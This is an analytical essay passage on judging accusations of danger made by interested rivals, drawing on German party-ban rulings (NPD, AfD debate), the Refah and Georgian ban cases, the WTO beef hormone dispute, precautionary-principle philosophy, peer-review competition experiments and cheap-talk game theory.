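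The judges first looked for the NPD's real aims, rather than its professed ones, in its programme, leaders' speeches, training materials and party newspapers. They concluded that the party wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", in which everyone else would lose most of their rights. This goal violated human dignity and the principle of democracy.

The next condition was active pursuit. Article 21 does not punish opinions, so a party can be banned only if it works systematically towards its aims, in a way that amounts to preparing to achieve them. That work may be legal. The NPD met this condition too.

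The last part was the possibility of success, which the judges called potentiality. They required "specific and weighty indications which suggest that it is at least possible" for the party's actions to succeed, and they expressly gave up the 1956 view. The case against the NPD failed on this requirement. The party had 5,048 members at the end of 2013, down from 28,000 in 1969. It had won 1.3 percent in the 2013 federal election and had no seats in the federal parliament or any state parliament. Its 367 local council seats were mostly in the east. The Federal Constitutional Court's official summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), adds that other parties refused to form coalitions with it and that it had managed to dominate local life only in the tiny village of Jamel. Violence could have changed the result, because the Court treats a party's use of force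 as a weighty sign that it may succeed.

The "at least possible" standard resembles maximin in considering only whether a disaster could happen, but it requires somebody to produce indications that it could. The Court lists where to look for them: membership, money, organisation, election results, alliances and public offices. Outsiders can check all of these. Once a party's aims are of the kind that can justify a ban, the size of the harm no longer matters, and the Court refuses to weigh proportionality separately. A would therefore gain nothing under such a test by inflating its claimed loss.

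The test also accepts some true warnings that stricter rules would reject. An honest A with good evidence of a one-in-ten chance of disaster could not show that the danger was likely and imminent, as American law has required since 1969, but it could probably show that success was possible. A warning of a one-in-a-million chance would fail, since the Court sees no need for a ban where success is "entirely unlikely". The judges gave no figure for where the line falls between those two.

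Because of this test, the NPD stayed legal despite its aims. Parliament responded in 2017 by adding a milder penalty to Article 21. The Court can now cut off a party's public funding because of its aims, without finding that the party could achieve them. It did this to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, in January 2024.

### "Sufficiently imminent" in Strasbourg

Refah Partisi, an Islamist party, won about 22 percent of the vote in Turkey's 1995 election, became the largest party in parliament and led a coalition government for a year. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998. In *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the ban did not violate the European Convention on Human Rights.

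The judges asked whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent", whether the party was answerable for its leaders' acts and speeches, and whether these gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy. Refah's leaders had spoken of separate legal systems for different religions and of introducing sharia, and some had left open the use of force. The party had enacted no such plan in government, but it had governed in coalition, and the judges thought it had a real potential to take power alone. A January 1997 poll forecast that it might win 67 percent of the vote about four years later.

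This standard of imminence is much looser than the American one. The Strasbourg judges held that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans, so in effect they treated a threat as imminent when the last good chance to stop it was near. But a four-year election forecast is weak evidence of imminence, and it measures popularity, which a harmless party can also have. The case against Refah therefore rested mainly on the speeches.

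| Decision | Aims | Conduct | Chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPD, 1956 | Hostile to the basic order | Active and aggressive pursuit | Irrelevant | Ban |
| Refah, 2003 | A society incompatible with democracy | Acts and speeches for which the party is answerable | "Sufficiently imminent" risk | Ban upheld |
| NPD, 2017 | Hostile to dignity, democracy or the rule of law | Systematic preparation | Specific signs that success is possible | No ban |

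The German judges consider their 2017 test fully compatible with the Strasbourg court's. They seem to be right if "imminent" means what it meant in the Refah case. Their view would be hard to defend on a stricter reading of the word, because the German test does not require a party to pose a specific danger yet.

### When the accuser helps to write the evidence

The 2017 case was the second attempt to ban the NPD. The federal government and both chambers of parliament had applied for a ban in 2001, but that case collapsed without any finding about how dangerous the party was. It collapsed because the intelligence services had paid informants in the NPD's federal and state leadership, and the applications quoted people who had worked for those services. The state's own agents might therefore have written or encouraged some of the statements it used as evidence against the party.

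This matters even if no informant lied. Suppose the leaders of a dangerous party would call for violence with probability 0.9, and those of a harmless party with probability 0.1. Hearing such a call multiplies the odds that the party is dangerous by nine. If informants who are paid for useful material raise the harmless party's probability to 0.6, the same call should multiply the odds by only 1.5, but an observer who doesn't know about the informants will still multiply them by nine.

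The Court later turned this experience into rules. The state must withdraw its informants and undercover agents from a party's executive committees by the time it announces that it intends to seek a ban, and it may not spy on the party's legal strategy. The applicant has to show that informants did not generate its evidence, and if doubts remain after investigation, the judges may not use that evidence against the party. In the second case the judges accepted written assurances from interior ministers that the state had met these requirements. They admitted that the ministers might have an interest in the outcome, but pointed out that a false assurance could wreck the case and carried a serious personal and political risk. Few accusers in the earlier cases faced comparable risks.

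Other rules limit selective quotation. A party is responsible for its leaders and its publications, but for ordinary members only when they act in a political context and the party approves or condones what they did. One alarming paragraph from an obscure member therefore proves little. The Court also told the Bundesrat that an anonymised list of party officials' criminal convictions was unusable. The Bundesrat had to supply the names, and the judges were then able to request the files in 54 of 57 cases.

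One exception weakens these protections. The judges may continue despite a serious breach of the rules on informants or fair trial if the need to prevent the danger clearly outweighs the breach. They still cannot ban a party without some sign that it might succeed, however great the harm it threatens, but an exaggerated account of the danger might lead them to excuse how the state obtained its evidence.

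### Who may apply and who decides

Only the Bundestag (the elected lower house), the Bundesrat and the federal government can ask the Court to ban a nationwide party. A rival party has to persuade one of them to apply. Until the Court rules, no authority may take action against the party's existence. A ban needs a two-thirds majority of all the members of the Senate that hears the case, which means six of its eight judges. This rule ended the first NPD case in 2003. Four of the seven judges who sat wanted to continue, but they were too few to overrule the three who thought the informants made that impossible.

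The accusers and the judges are not fully separate, because the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the judges. In 2016 the NPD complained that the Bundesrat was delaying the replacement of a judge whose term had run out, to improve the Bundesrat's chances of winning. That judge took no part in the final ruling, and the other seven unanimously rejected the ban. Two further safeguards make it harder for an accuser to pack the Court. Each judge needs a two-thirds majority, so rival parties usually have to agree on a candidate, and judges serve a single twelve-year term, so they never seek re-election.

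An accused party can't start proceedings to clear its name, as the NPD complained. Its rivals can call it unconstitutional for years without submitting their evidence to a court.

### The dispute over the AfD

The AfD (Alternative for Germany), a nationalist party that campaigns mainly against immigration, came second in the 2025 federal election with about a fifth of the vote. In September 2026 it won 43.8 percent in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, according to Radio Hamburg's *Senator Grote unterstützt Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren*. On 8 December the state's parliament is due to vote on whether to make the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, premier.

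Nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD by early December 2026, and politicians were still arguing about whether to prepare an application. Unternehmen-Heute's *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* reports that Gordon Schnieder, the Christian Democrat who chairs the conference of state premiers, supports a joint federal and state working group to gather facts that would stand up in court. Social Democrats, Greens and the Left welcomed this. The premiers meet on 10 December. Knauth's *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026) reports that the interior ministers ended their meeting on 4 December without agreeing on a next step.

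Supporters of a ban say that the AfD wants to define Germans by descent and make it possible to take passports away from citizens with a migration background. They cite a legal opinion that the Society for Civil Rights, a campaigning organisation, published in June, and add that leading AfD politicians have called for the arbitrary prosecution of opponents. If these charges are right, the AfD's aims have much the same defect as the NPD's. *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running record by the investigative newsroom Correctiv, notes that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, want proceedings as soon as possible against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on four eastern state branches.

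Opponents of a ban include people who strongly dislike the AfD. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warns that a case could take years and still fail, as the NPD cases did. Markus Söder of Bavaria fears making the party a martyr. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argues that excluding a party instead of answering it would damage trust in the state and leave voters' concerns about migration and the economy unresolved. In an INSA poll of 1,000 people in May 2026, 47 percent opposed a ban, 38 percent supported one and 15 percent were undecided.

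Under the 2017 test, the possibility of success is probably the easiest part to prove against a party that may soon run a state. The harder questions are what the party as a whole aims to do and how far its leaders actively pursue those aims. The domestic intelligence agency classified the entire AfD as right-wing extremist in May 2025. The AfD challenged this in a Cologne court, which largely granted its urgent application in February 2026, and the main hearing begins on 10 March 2027, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Saxony's interior minister, Armin Schuster, points out that the Cologne judges are testing the evidence against a lower standard than a ban would require.

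The AfD complains that its competitors want to ban it because they are losing. After Schnieder backed the working group, the AfD's deputy parliamentary leader, Sebastian Münzenmaier, said that the Christian Democrats were running out of arguments in democratic competition. The complaint has some force, because every body that could apply for a ban consists of rival politicians, who would compete for the AfD's voters and offices if it disappeared. The Greens want as broad a majority as possible behind an application, but that would not make the applicants independent.

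However, self-interest is a weaker guide to who supports a ban than the AfD suggests. Chancellor Friedrich Merz is sceptical about a ban, and the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, says one must govern the AfD away, not ban it away, even though both belong to parties that compete with it for conservative voters. The AfD's denials are also self-interested, since it has the most to lose. Judges should give little weight to either side's word, and the rules on evidence give them other material to rely on.

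Rhein-Zeitung's *Schnieder für Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD und Linken* (2026) reports that in October Schnieder wanted the working group to examine the Left as well, and asked Social Democrats and Greens to apply the same standard to it as to the AfD. A common standard protects parties if judges apply it to the evidence about each one separately, but not if politicians make one investigation a condition of another.

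Officials have also prepared for an AfD minister with measures less drastic than a ban. The interior ministers replaced their unanimity rule with a majority of 13 out of 16, so that no single state can block the rest. The Bundestag has passed a bill that would let the intelligence services restrict cooperation with a state if there is factual evidence that sharing information would seriously harm overriding security interests. Both measures limit what a party could do in office while leaving its voters represented.

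### When the accuser may control the judge

In Georgia, 88 members of parliament from the ruling party, Georgian Dream, have asked the Constitutional Court to ban five opposition parties. According to The Messenger's *Constitutional Court to Hear Case Seeking Ban on Five Opposition Parties* (2026), they allege that the parties tried or aimed to overthrow the constitutional order by violence, committed sabotage against the state, and refused to recognise elected officials as legitimate. Georgian Dream says a ban would rid the country of radicalism and bring stability. Its opponents call the case a Soviet-style attempt to set up one-party rule, according to Matsaberidze's *GD Seeks Constitutional Ban on Georgia's Opposition* (2026).

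The case was still undecided in early December. The court opened its main hearings on 21 October and has scheduled the final one for 15 December, according to Sputnik Грузия's *Запрет пяти оппозиционных партий в Грузии* (2026), a report by the Georgian service of a Russian state outlet. The report says the main complaint against the parties formed after 2012 is that they failed to distance themselves from the United National Movement, which governed until that year. German judges would ask what each party had itself done or approved.

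Georgia's prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, said in September that the decision on whether to ban opposition parties was entirely up to the court. In the same remarks, reported in The Messenger's *Kobakhidze Awaits Court Ruling on Georgian Dream Bid to Ban Opposition Parties* (2026), he called the opposition's quarrels "an echo of weakness". Under the 2017 German test, a party's weakness is a reason not to ban it.

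Critics doubt that the court is independent. Transparency International Georgia's *Ivanishvili MPs’ Lawsuit Seeking to Ban Political Parties Contravenes Article 23(3)* calls it compliant and criticizes it for admitting the latest version of the claim in barely three weeks. In October the court also refused a judge's own request to step aside, as DFWatch's *Georgia’s Constitutional Court rejects recusal in opposition ban case* (2026) reports. None of this proves that the government controls the outcome, and an honest court can also act quickly. But if a court would ban the government's rivals whether or not they were dangerous, the wording of the constitution would protect nobody, and outsiders could not infer from the ruling that the danger was real. They would have to examine the evidence for themselves.

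### Too weak to ban, then too strong

The 2017 test seems paradoxical. A party with dangerous aims is safe from a ban while it is too small to succeed, but by the time it can succeed, it may have so many voters, offices and allies that nobody is able or willing to ban it.

The Court's wording leaves a wide gap between those two points, because success only has to be possible and applicants can therefore act long before a party is close to power. The judges also found that the NPD had no prospect of success at the time, so the state can apply again if the party grows. To prevent every application, a party would have to block the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. With a third of the seats in the Bundestag, it could already block that chamber's choice of judges, although since 2024 the Bundesrat can elect them instead. The second NPD case took more than three years from application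 to judgment, so a party that grew fast enough could still get from the first point to the second before a ruling. The AfD took twelve years to go from 4.7 percent to about 21 percent in federal elections, which was enough time for a case. For much of that period, its critics would have found its aims harder to prove than its prospects.

Evidence that a party could succeed appears at the same time as its accusers' motive to ban it. Competitors gain little from banning a party with 1 percent of the vote but a lot from banning one with 25 percent, whether it is dangerous or merely popular. Requiring proof that success is possible excludes exaggerated claims about weak parties, but it can't distinguish a strong enemy of democracy from a strong opponent of the government. That distinction depends on proof of the party's aims and its active pursuit of them, and on judges the accuser doesn't control.

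An assembly dividing the future would have to change one part of the test and ask whether B could succeed after receiving its share. The German judges assessed the NPD by the means it already had, but the assembly would be giving B new ones. With few followers and no weapons, B might look as harmless as the NPD and still be able to do everything A fears once it owned a galaxy. The answer would depend partly on the size of the share and on how well B's neighbours could defend themselves. A smaller share might therefore remove the danger to them without excluding B, but it would not protect anyone B mistreated inside its own borders.

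## The beef hormone dispute: precaution under a duty to show evidence

Governments, like political parties, can gain by calling their competitors dangerous. A government that wants to shield its farmers from foreign beef can tell its citizens that the beef causes cancer. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, have promised to limit their tariffs, so a health rule is one of the few ways left to shut a competitor out. Precautionary principles, which recommend acting against some dangers before they are proved, seem open to this kind of abuse, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics expect protectionists to exploit them. Yet some imported food really is dangerous, and few governments would join an organisation that made them wait for people to fall ill before restricting such food.

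### The treaty's safeguards

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food and pests. Each country may choose its own level of protection, even one stricter than international standards, but accepts four limits in return.

A country must base its measure on a risk assessment, which evaluates the potential harm to health, and it needs sufficient scientific evidence to keep the measure in force. Under Article 5.5, it must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences in how strictly it treats different risks if these lead to discrimination or a "disguised restriction on international trade". Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a country act provisionally on the information it has, as long as it seeks more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

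A government can't meet any of these conditions just by describing a worse disease. If another country complains, a panel of outsiders hears the case, so neither government judges its own claim.

### The ban and the evidence for it

In 1981 the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, restricted the use of hormones to fatten cattle. A 1988 directive turned this into a general ban, which also covered imported beef from treated animals. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones much more, challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996. The case concerned six hormones, three natural and three synthetic. A panel ruled against the Europeans in 1997, and both sides appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body, which reviews panels' legal reasoning, gave its decision in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

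The Europeans had submitted a lot of scientific evidence. Some of it dealt directly with hormones used to fatten cattle, including a report for their own scientific committees and two by an international expert committee on food additives. These reports concluded that five of the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The rest of the evidence, chiefly monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer and articles by individual scientists, showed that such hormones can cause cancer but didn't examine the residues left in meat.

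Science can never prove that a substance will never do harm, and the Appellate Body held that a country can't rely on the uncertainty this leaves. This rules out the claim that worked under maximin, where it was enough that nobody could show the catastrophe was impossible. But the judges refused to set a minimum size for the risk or to require anyone to quantify it.

The judges also didn't require a scientific consensus. A government may act in good faith on a minority view from "qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and imminent. Dr Lucier, one of the panel's own expert advisers, gave the Europeans something close to this. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating beef from hormone-treated cattle. The judges worked out that this could mean up to 371 cases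 in a European Union of 371 million people. They still found his opinion insufficient, because he hadn't studied the residues himself and his view conflicted with the findings of those who had. A minority view therefore counts if it comes from people who have investigated the matter in dispute.

The cancer monographs failed because they established a risk from the hormones in general, while the treaty required an assessment of the risk from residues of those hormones in meat. A's strongest material against B would often have the same weakness. A history of movements that resemble B and turned murderous is relevant, but it is not an assessment of what B would do with the share the assembly is considering giving it.

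The Europeans also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel had refused to count this as part of a risk assessment. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the treaty concerns risk "in human societies as they actually exist". But it found only one study that discussed the problem systematically, and that study offered a theoretical framework without investigating what happened on farms or at borders. By the same standard, A could argue that B would break its promises, but would have to examine B's record of keeping them.

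For the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, there was almost no evidence. The Americans and Canadians had studies of it but declined to submit them, saying they were confidential. The Europeans lost on this hormone too, because nobody had put a risk assessment before the panel. This result is uncomfortable because the countries that withheld the evidence benefited from its absence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar concern that, if a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its makers may deliberately avoid finding out whether it is. An assembly could reduce the problem by requiring B to open its records and treating a refusal as some evidence against B.

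The Europeans' broadest argument was that the precautionary principle had become part of international law. The judges declined to settle that question. They held that the principle doesn't override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment, and that the treaty already reflects the principle, notably in Article 5.7 on provisional measures. The Europeans had expressly said they were not relying on that article, so they were in effect asking to take precautions without its duty to keep looking for evidence.

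### Why the motive didn't matter

The panel had also found that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. It compared the hormones with carbadox and olaquindox, two additives that European farmers could put in piglets' feed. Carbadox was a known carcinogen. Yet Europe set no limit on residues of either additive in pork, while allowing no residues from hormones used to fatten cattle. The panel noted that Europe had a surplus of beef but wanted its pork to compete abroad.

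The Appellate Body agreed that the difference in treatment was unjustifiable, but it overturned the finding of a disguised restriction. It treated an unexplained inconsistency as only a "warning" signal, which judges must weigh with everything else. The record showed real public anxiety about cancer and scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs, and the ban also applied to Europe's own farmers. The Appellate Body therefore ruled against the ban because of its evidence, not its motive. The European Commission (1998) welcomed the outcome, noting that the judges had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions.

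A rule against only bad faith would have allowed this ban. The evidence test also covers people who sincerely believe their own exaggerations, and judges can apply it without deciding who is sincere.

The comparison with pigs suggests that if A wants to exclude B because of a doctrine or a weapons programme, the assembly could ask whether A objects to the same thing in its allies or in itself. Accepting one's own rule is some evidence of good faith, as it was for the Europeans, but it is weak evidence if the rule barely affects the accuser. Before the ban, European farmers had treated a much smaller proportion of their cattle than American and Canadian farmers had. A could likewise propose a rule that applies to everybody but in practice restricts only B.

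### A settlement without a verdict

The Europeans had until May 1999 to comply, but they kept the ban. That July the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada to do the same for 11.3 million Canadian dollars. Both countries imposed duties of 100 percent on selected products, and the American list included Roquefort cheese.

In 2003 the Europeans, citing new studies, made the ban on one hormone, oestradiol, permanent and declared the ban on the other five provisional. They argued that the sanctions should therefore end. A second panel disagreed, but in 2008 the Appellate Body found serious faults in the panel's work. Two of the panel's scientific advisers had taken part in the international assessments that the Europeans were disputing, so they were helping to judge their own work. The Appellate Body couldn't determine from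 the record whether the new ban complied with the treaty.

Nobody ever determined it. In 2009 the United States agreed to phase out its sanctions in return for a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and Canada made a similar deal in 2011. The European Union still has its ban. The provisional part has lasted more than twenty years, which suggests that a duty to review has little effect without a deadline and someone to enforce it.

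### From possible to credible

The WTO judges were interpreting a treaty, but philosophers have asked more generally how much evidence should trigger precaution. The best argument for requiring some comes from Neil Manson. In his analysis, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, every precautionary principle specifies a kind of damage, how much one must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. In what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic and the link need only be possible.

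Manson objects that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. This objection has the same form as the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. If A may claim that B could ruin the galaxies, B may claim that excluding B could ruin them, and the catastrophe principle then forbids both including B and excluding it.

The obvious response is to require some preliminary evidence, but Turner and Hartzell ask how much. Every risky activity counts as a threat if the requirement is too weak, but if it is too strong, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. The hormone ruling falls in between, since it requires specific research by qualified people but neither a consensus nor a minimum probability.

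Stephen Gardiner's answer was to apply maximin only to realistic outcomes, and Sunstein replied that calling an outcome unrealistic already involves judging its probability. The philosopher David Resnik offers a partial solution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would judge a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precision, simplicity, explanatory power and precedent, and he accepts that a plausible threat may be extremely improbable. This lets people screen threats without estimating probabilities. But an invented story can meet most of these criteria. For example, A's six-step story about how B would turn dangerous is coherent and fairly precise, and it has precedents.

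### An understood mechanism

Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, asks for something harder to invent. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, argues that people must act against a danger, even if they can't put a number on its probability, when three conditions hold:

1. The possible losses are massive.
2. The likelihood is significant, because people understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and can see that the conditions for it are accumulating.
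3. The costs of prevention are not excessive.

In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, Shue calls the second condition the "anti-paranoia requirement" and illustrates it with the idea that all the oxygen on Earth might burst into flame. That would be a disaster, but we know of no mechanism that could cause it. For climate change, scientists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat and can measure how much of the gas is building up.

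*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a version of the principle that asks only for a "scientifically plausible mechanism", and A's story might pass that test. Shue also demands that the conditions for the harm be accumulating, so he would ask how much of the story has already happened, such as whether B's doctrine is hardening or a faction has gained control. Outsiders can investigate these questions, and A can't change the answers by claiming a larger loss.

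Suppose, as before, that each of the six steps has a one-in-ten chance once the earlier ones have happened. If none has happened, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a million. It rises to one in 1,000 if investigators confirm that the first three steps have happened, and to one in 100 if they confirm the fourth. The break-even credence for a loss of 1,000 was about one in 200, so expected value would justify excluding B only once the fourth step was confirmed.

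Shue's test might exclude B after three steps. Once the likelihood is significant, he stops weighing the exact probability and wants to push it as close to zero as possible without excessive costs. At one in 1,000, including B is still better by about 4 in expectation, so his caution would give up that gain. He could fairly reply that nobody knows that each step has a one-in-ten chance, and he stresses that an unknown probability need not be small.

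The third condition can also let exaggeration back in, because whether a sacrifice is excessive depends partly on the size of the loss it prevents. Excluding a harmless B sacrifices 20 units, which is large compared with a loss of 50 but trivial compared with a loss of a million. A would therefore gain by exaggerating the loss, but only after showing that the conditions for that loss are accumulating.

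Shue offers his conditions as sufficient for action, not necessary. An assembly that ignored every warning that did not meet them would go further than he does and would miss some real dangers. With asbestos, for example, people noticed that workers were falling ill before anyone understood how the fibres did the damage, so regulators who strictly required an understood mechanism would have had to wait.

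But it would not always mean waiting until a disaster was near. Shue points to the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the UN's climate panel judged its collapse unlikely this century, but research in 2014 found that the collapse was already irreversible, though it would probably take another 200 to 300 years. On that evidence, the last chance to prevent it had passed before most people noticed.

### A remedy that passes its own rule

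The philosopher Daniel Steel tests the precaution as well as the threat. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he requires consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of two consistent precautions. In Steel's procedure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the user chooses a safety target and then looks for the weakest evidence requirement that still gives consistent advice.

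Suppose the assembly wants to avoid any loss of 1,000 or more, and at first rejects any option for which nobody can rule out such a loss. A's story is then enough to reject including B. But the remedy, excluding B, fails the same test, because B may claim that only its people could head off some later disaster. Since the rule rejects both options, the assembly has to ask for more evidence. It might next require signs that outsiders can check. If A can document a weapons programme and B has only its story, the rule now supports excluding B and gives no reason against it. If neither has any evidence, A's claim fails and B is included.

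This answers Manson well, because two wild stories no longer produce a deadlock, and it also removes A's incentive to invent one. But the outcome depends heavily on the safety target. If the assembly wanted to avoid any loss of 20 or more, excluding B would itself violate the target, because excluding a good neighbour means a loss of exactly 20. A would argue for a high target and B for a low one.

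Threats raise a worse problem, because Steel's test, applied mechanically, could reward a group for making itself dangerous. Suppose B builds weapons and announces that it will use them if the others exclude it. Outsiders can now check the evidence that exclusion would lead to catastrophe, so under the rule, they should not exclude B. A harmless B would not have this protection.

The assembly can probably avoid this problem by looking for a different remedy. It might give B a smaller share, inspect it or forbid it certain weapons. Under Steel's efficiency requirement, any of these would be preferable to exclusion if it met the safety target with fewer drawbacks. A wants all of B's share, so it will say that half-measures can't work, but it would need evidence for that claim too.

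Steel's test only excludes rules that forbid the remedy they prescribe. A rule can pass it without being fully rational. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary decision rules conflict with reasonable conditions on rational choice, and Stewart extends his results to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or values can't be compared.

### What beef can't show

Scientists can feed animals a hormone at different doses and measure the residues. Toxicologists then usually divide the level that proved acceptable in animals by 100 before applying it to people, to allow for what they don't know. Nobody can run an experiment on how B would govern a galaxy, and value systems have no established safety factor. The assembly could give B a small territory and watch what happens, but B, unlike cattle, might behave better because it knows it is being tested.

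The hormone ruling still helps somewhat here, because the judges accepted that a risk assessment can include questions that a laboratory couldn't settle, such as whether farmers would obey the rules. They required systematic study of these questions. For B, this would mean studying how it treats its dissenters, whether it keeps agreements and how it uses the power it already has.

The other difference is that mistakes in trade disputes can be repaired. If the European ban was a mistake, lifting it would let North American farmers sell their beef the next day, and the sanctions roughly measured the value of the sales they had lost. If the assembly excludes B and others settle B's galaxies, an apology in 10,000 years may be worth very little. The Americans could also lawfully answer the ban with duties on cheese, while B would have no lawful way to retaliate, and any retaliation would look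 like proof that A had been right.

Provisional measures may therefore be the most useful idea to take from the treaty, provided they really are temporary. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, a reversible option has an extra value that an irreversible one lacks. The assembly could hold B's share in reserve, rather than exclude B, while investigators assessed A's claim.

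Europe's long-lasting provisional ban suggests how to design such a reserve. European beef farmers faced less foreign competition during the ban, so they had little reason to demand a quick review. Similarly, A should get no benefit from the reserved share while the inquiry continues, or it will always ask for one more study. The assembly should also set a deadline and say in advance what happens if the evidence is still missing by then. If B then receives its share, A has a reason to investigate quickly, but a dangerous B has a reason to obstruct the inquiry until the deadline passes. The assembly would therefore have to extend the deadline for as long as B withheld its records.

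## Contests in which rivals judge one another

A panel of outsiders judged the hormone ban, but an assembly dividing the future may have none to call on. Every group that knows B well enough to judge it may also want part of B's share, and in that case the assembly couldn't separate accusers from judges the way German law tries to. Scientists face a milder version of this problem when they review papers by their rivals for journal space and jobs. Experimenters have measured how people behave in such contests, and economists have studied which rules would give participants a reason to be honest.

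### Marking down the competition

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) modeled scientific publishing as a game in which 144 people drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, participants also scored three pictures by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores were displayed and earned money for their artists. In one version, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the successful artists split the reward, so each earned less when more of them succeeded.

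The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an account by one of the experimenters, reports that many reviewers deliberately gave low scores to artists who had chosen the same exhibition. Reviewers also agreed less with one another. To assess the effect on selection, the experimenters collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people online who had no stake in the outcome. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative but no better on average. It also led reviewers to reject many more good pictures, the equivalent of wrongful exclusion for value systems, while more of the weaker pictures got through without competition, the equivalent of wrongful inclusion.

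But people cheat less than they could. In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) put 140 players in groups of five and gave each player three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each player then scored all five lists, including their own, for originality. The player with the highest total in each group won 500 Swedish kronor (about $50) and the others got 50 kronor each. A purely selfish player would give themselves 10 and everyone else 0. If all five did that, they would tie and the winner would be picked by chance.

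Only eight of the 140 players went that far. On average, players gave themselves 7.14 and their rivals 4.32. Some of that gap may be sincere, since people can easily overrate their own ideas. The scores were still informative. The player ranked first by an objective measure won 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, and the player ranked last never won.

Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this restraint to a dislike of looking like a cheat. In their model, winning is worth $1-\theta c$, where $c$ is how much the others think the winner cheated and $\theta$ is how much the winner minds. A would have less reason for restraint than these players, because the prize is far larger and nobody may ever learn whether its accusation was fair.

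Rivals also learn to mark down their closest competitors. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) told 55 students to manipulate a ranking game. Each student had a value from 1 to 20, saw the values of four other players and ranked those four. In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96 percent ranked their closest competitors last and players whose values were far from their own first.

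If groups dividing the future behave like these students, an accusation will be better evidence of how closely two groups compete than of how dangerous the accused is. A group might attack a harmless rival that wants the same galaxies and speak well of a dangerous group that wants different ones.

### Why costless claims lose their information

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model, when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the proof but confirms the theorem.

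Suppose B's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and A knows the value. The assembly wants to cut B's share by exactly that amount, and A wants the cut to be 0.1 larger. If the assembly believed A's figure, A would overstate the danger by 0.1. The assembly would learn to subtract 0.1, A would then add 0.2, and so on, so the assembly could not keep believing any exact figure A gave.

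A has no reason to lie if its message is cruder and says only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The assembly then cuts B's share by the average of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, A wants a cut of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A therefore does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the general condition. If A wants a cut that is too large by $b$, and $m_0, m_1, m_2,\dots$ are the boundaries between the ranges, then

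$$m_{i+1}-m_i=(m_i-m_{i-1})+4b$$

Each range must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $b=0.05$, A can distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, only one range is left and A's message conveys no information. Because the highest range is the longest, A's most alarming message is its least precise.

In the earlier sections, A has a stronger bias. It wants B excluded whatever the truth is, so the assembly learns almost nothing from A's word alone. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk between two parties with directly opposed interests leaves both exactly as well off as babble would, while full honesty is possible if their interests coincide.

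The theory assumes a listener who knows the speaker's motives and discounts the message accordingly. A decision-maker who uses maximin doesn't discount anything, so A's claim can change the decision even though it carries no information. The simple model also has only one speaker, so it doesn't cover allies who agree to repeat A's warning.

### Evidence that others can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and disclosure models at the other. The economists Grossman and Milgrom introduced disclosure models in 1981. In these models, people may withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify whatever they show.

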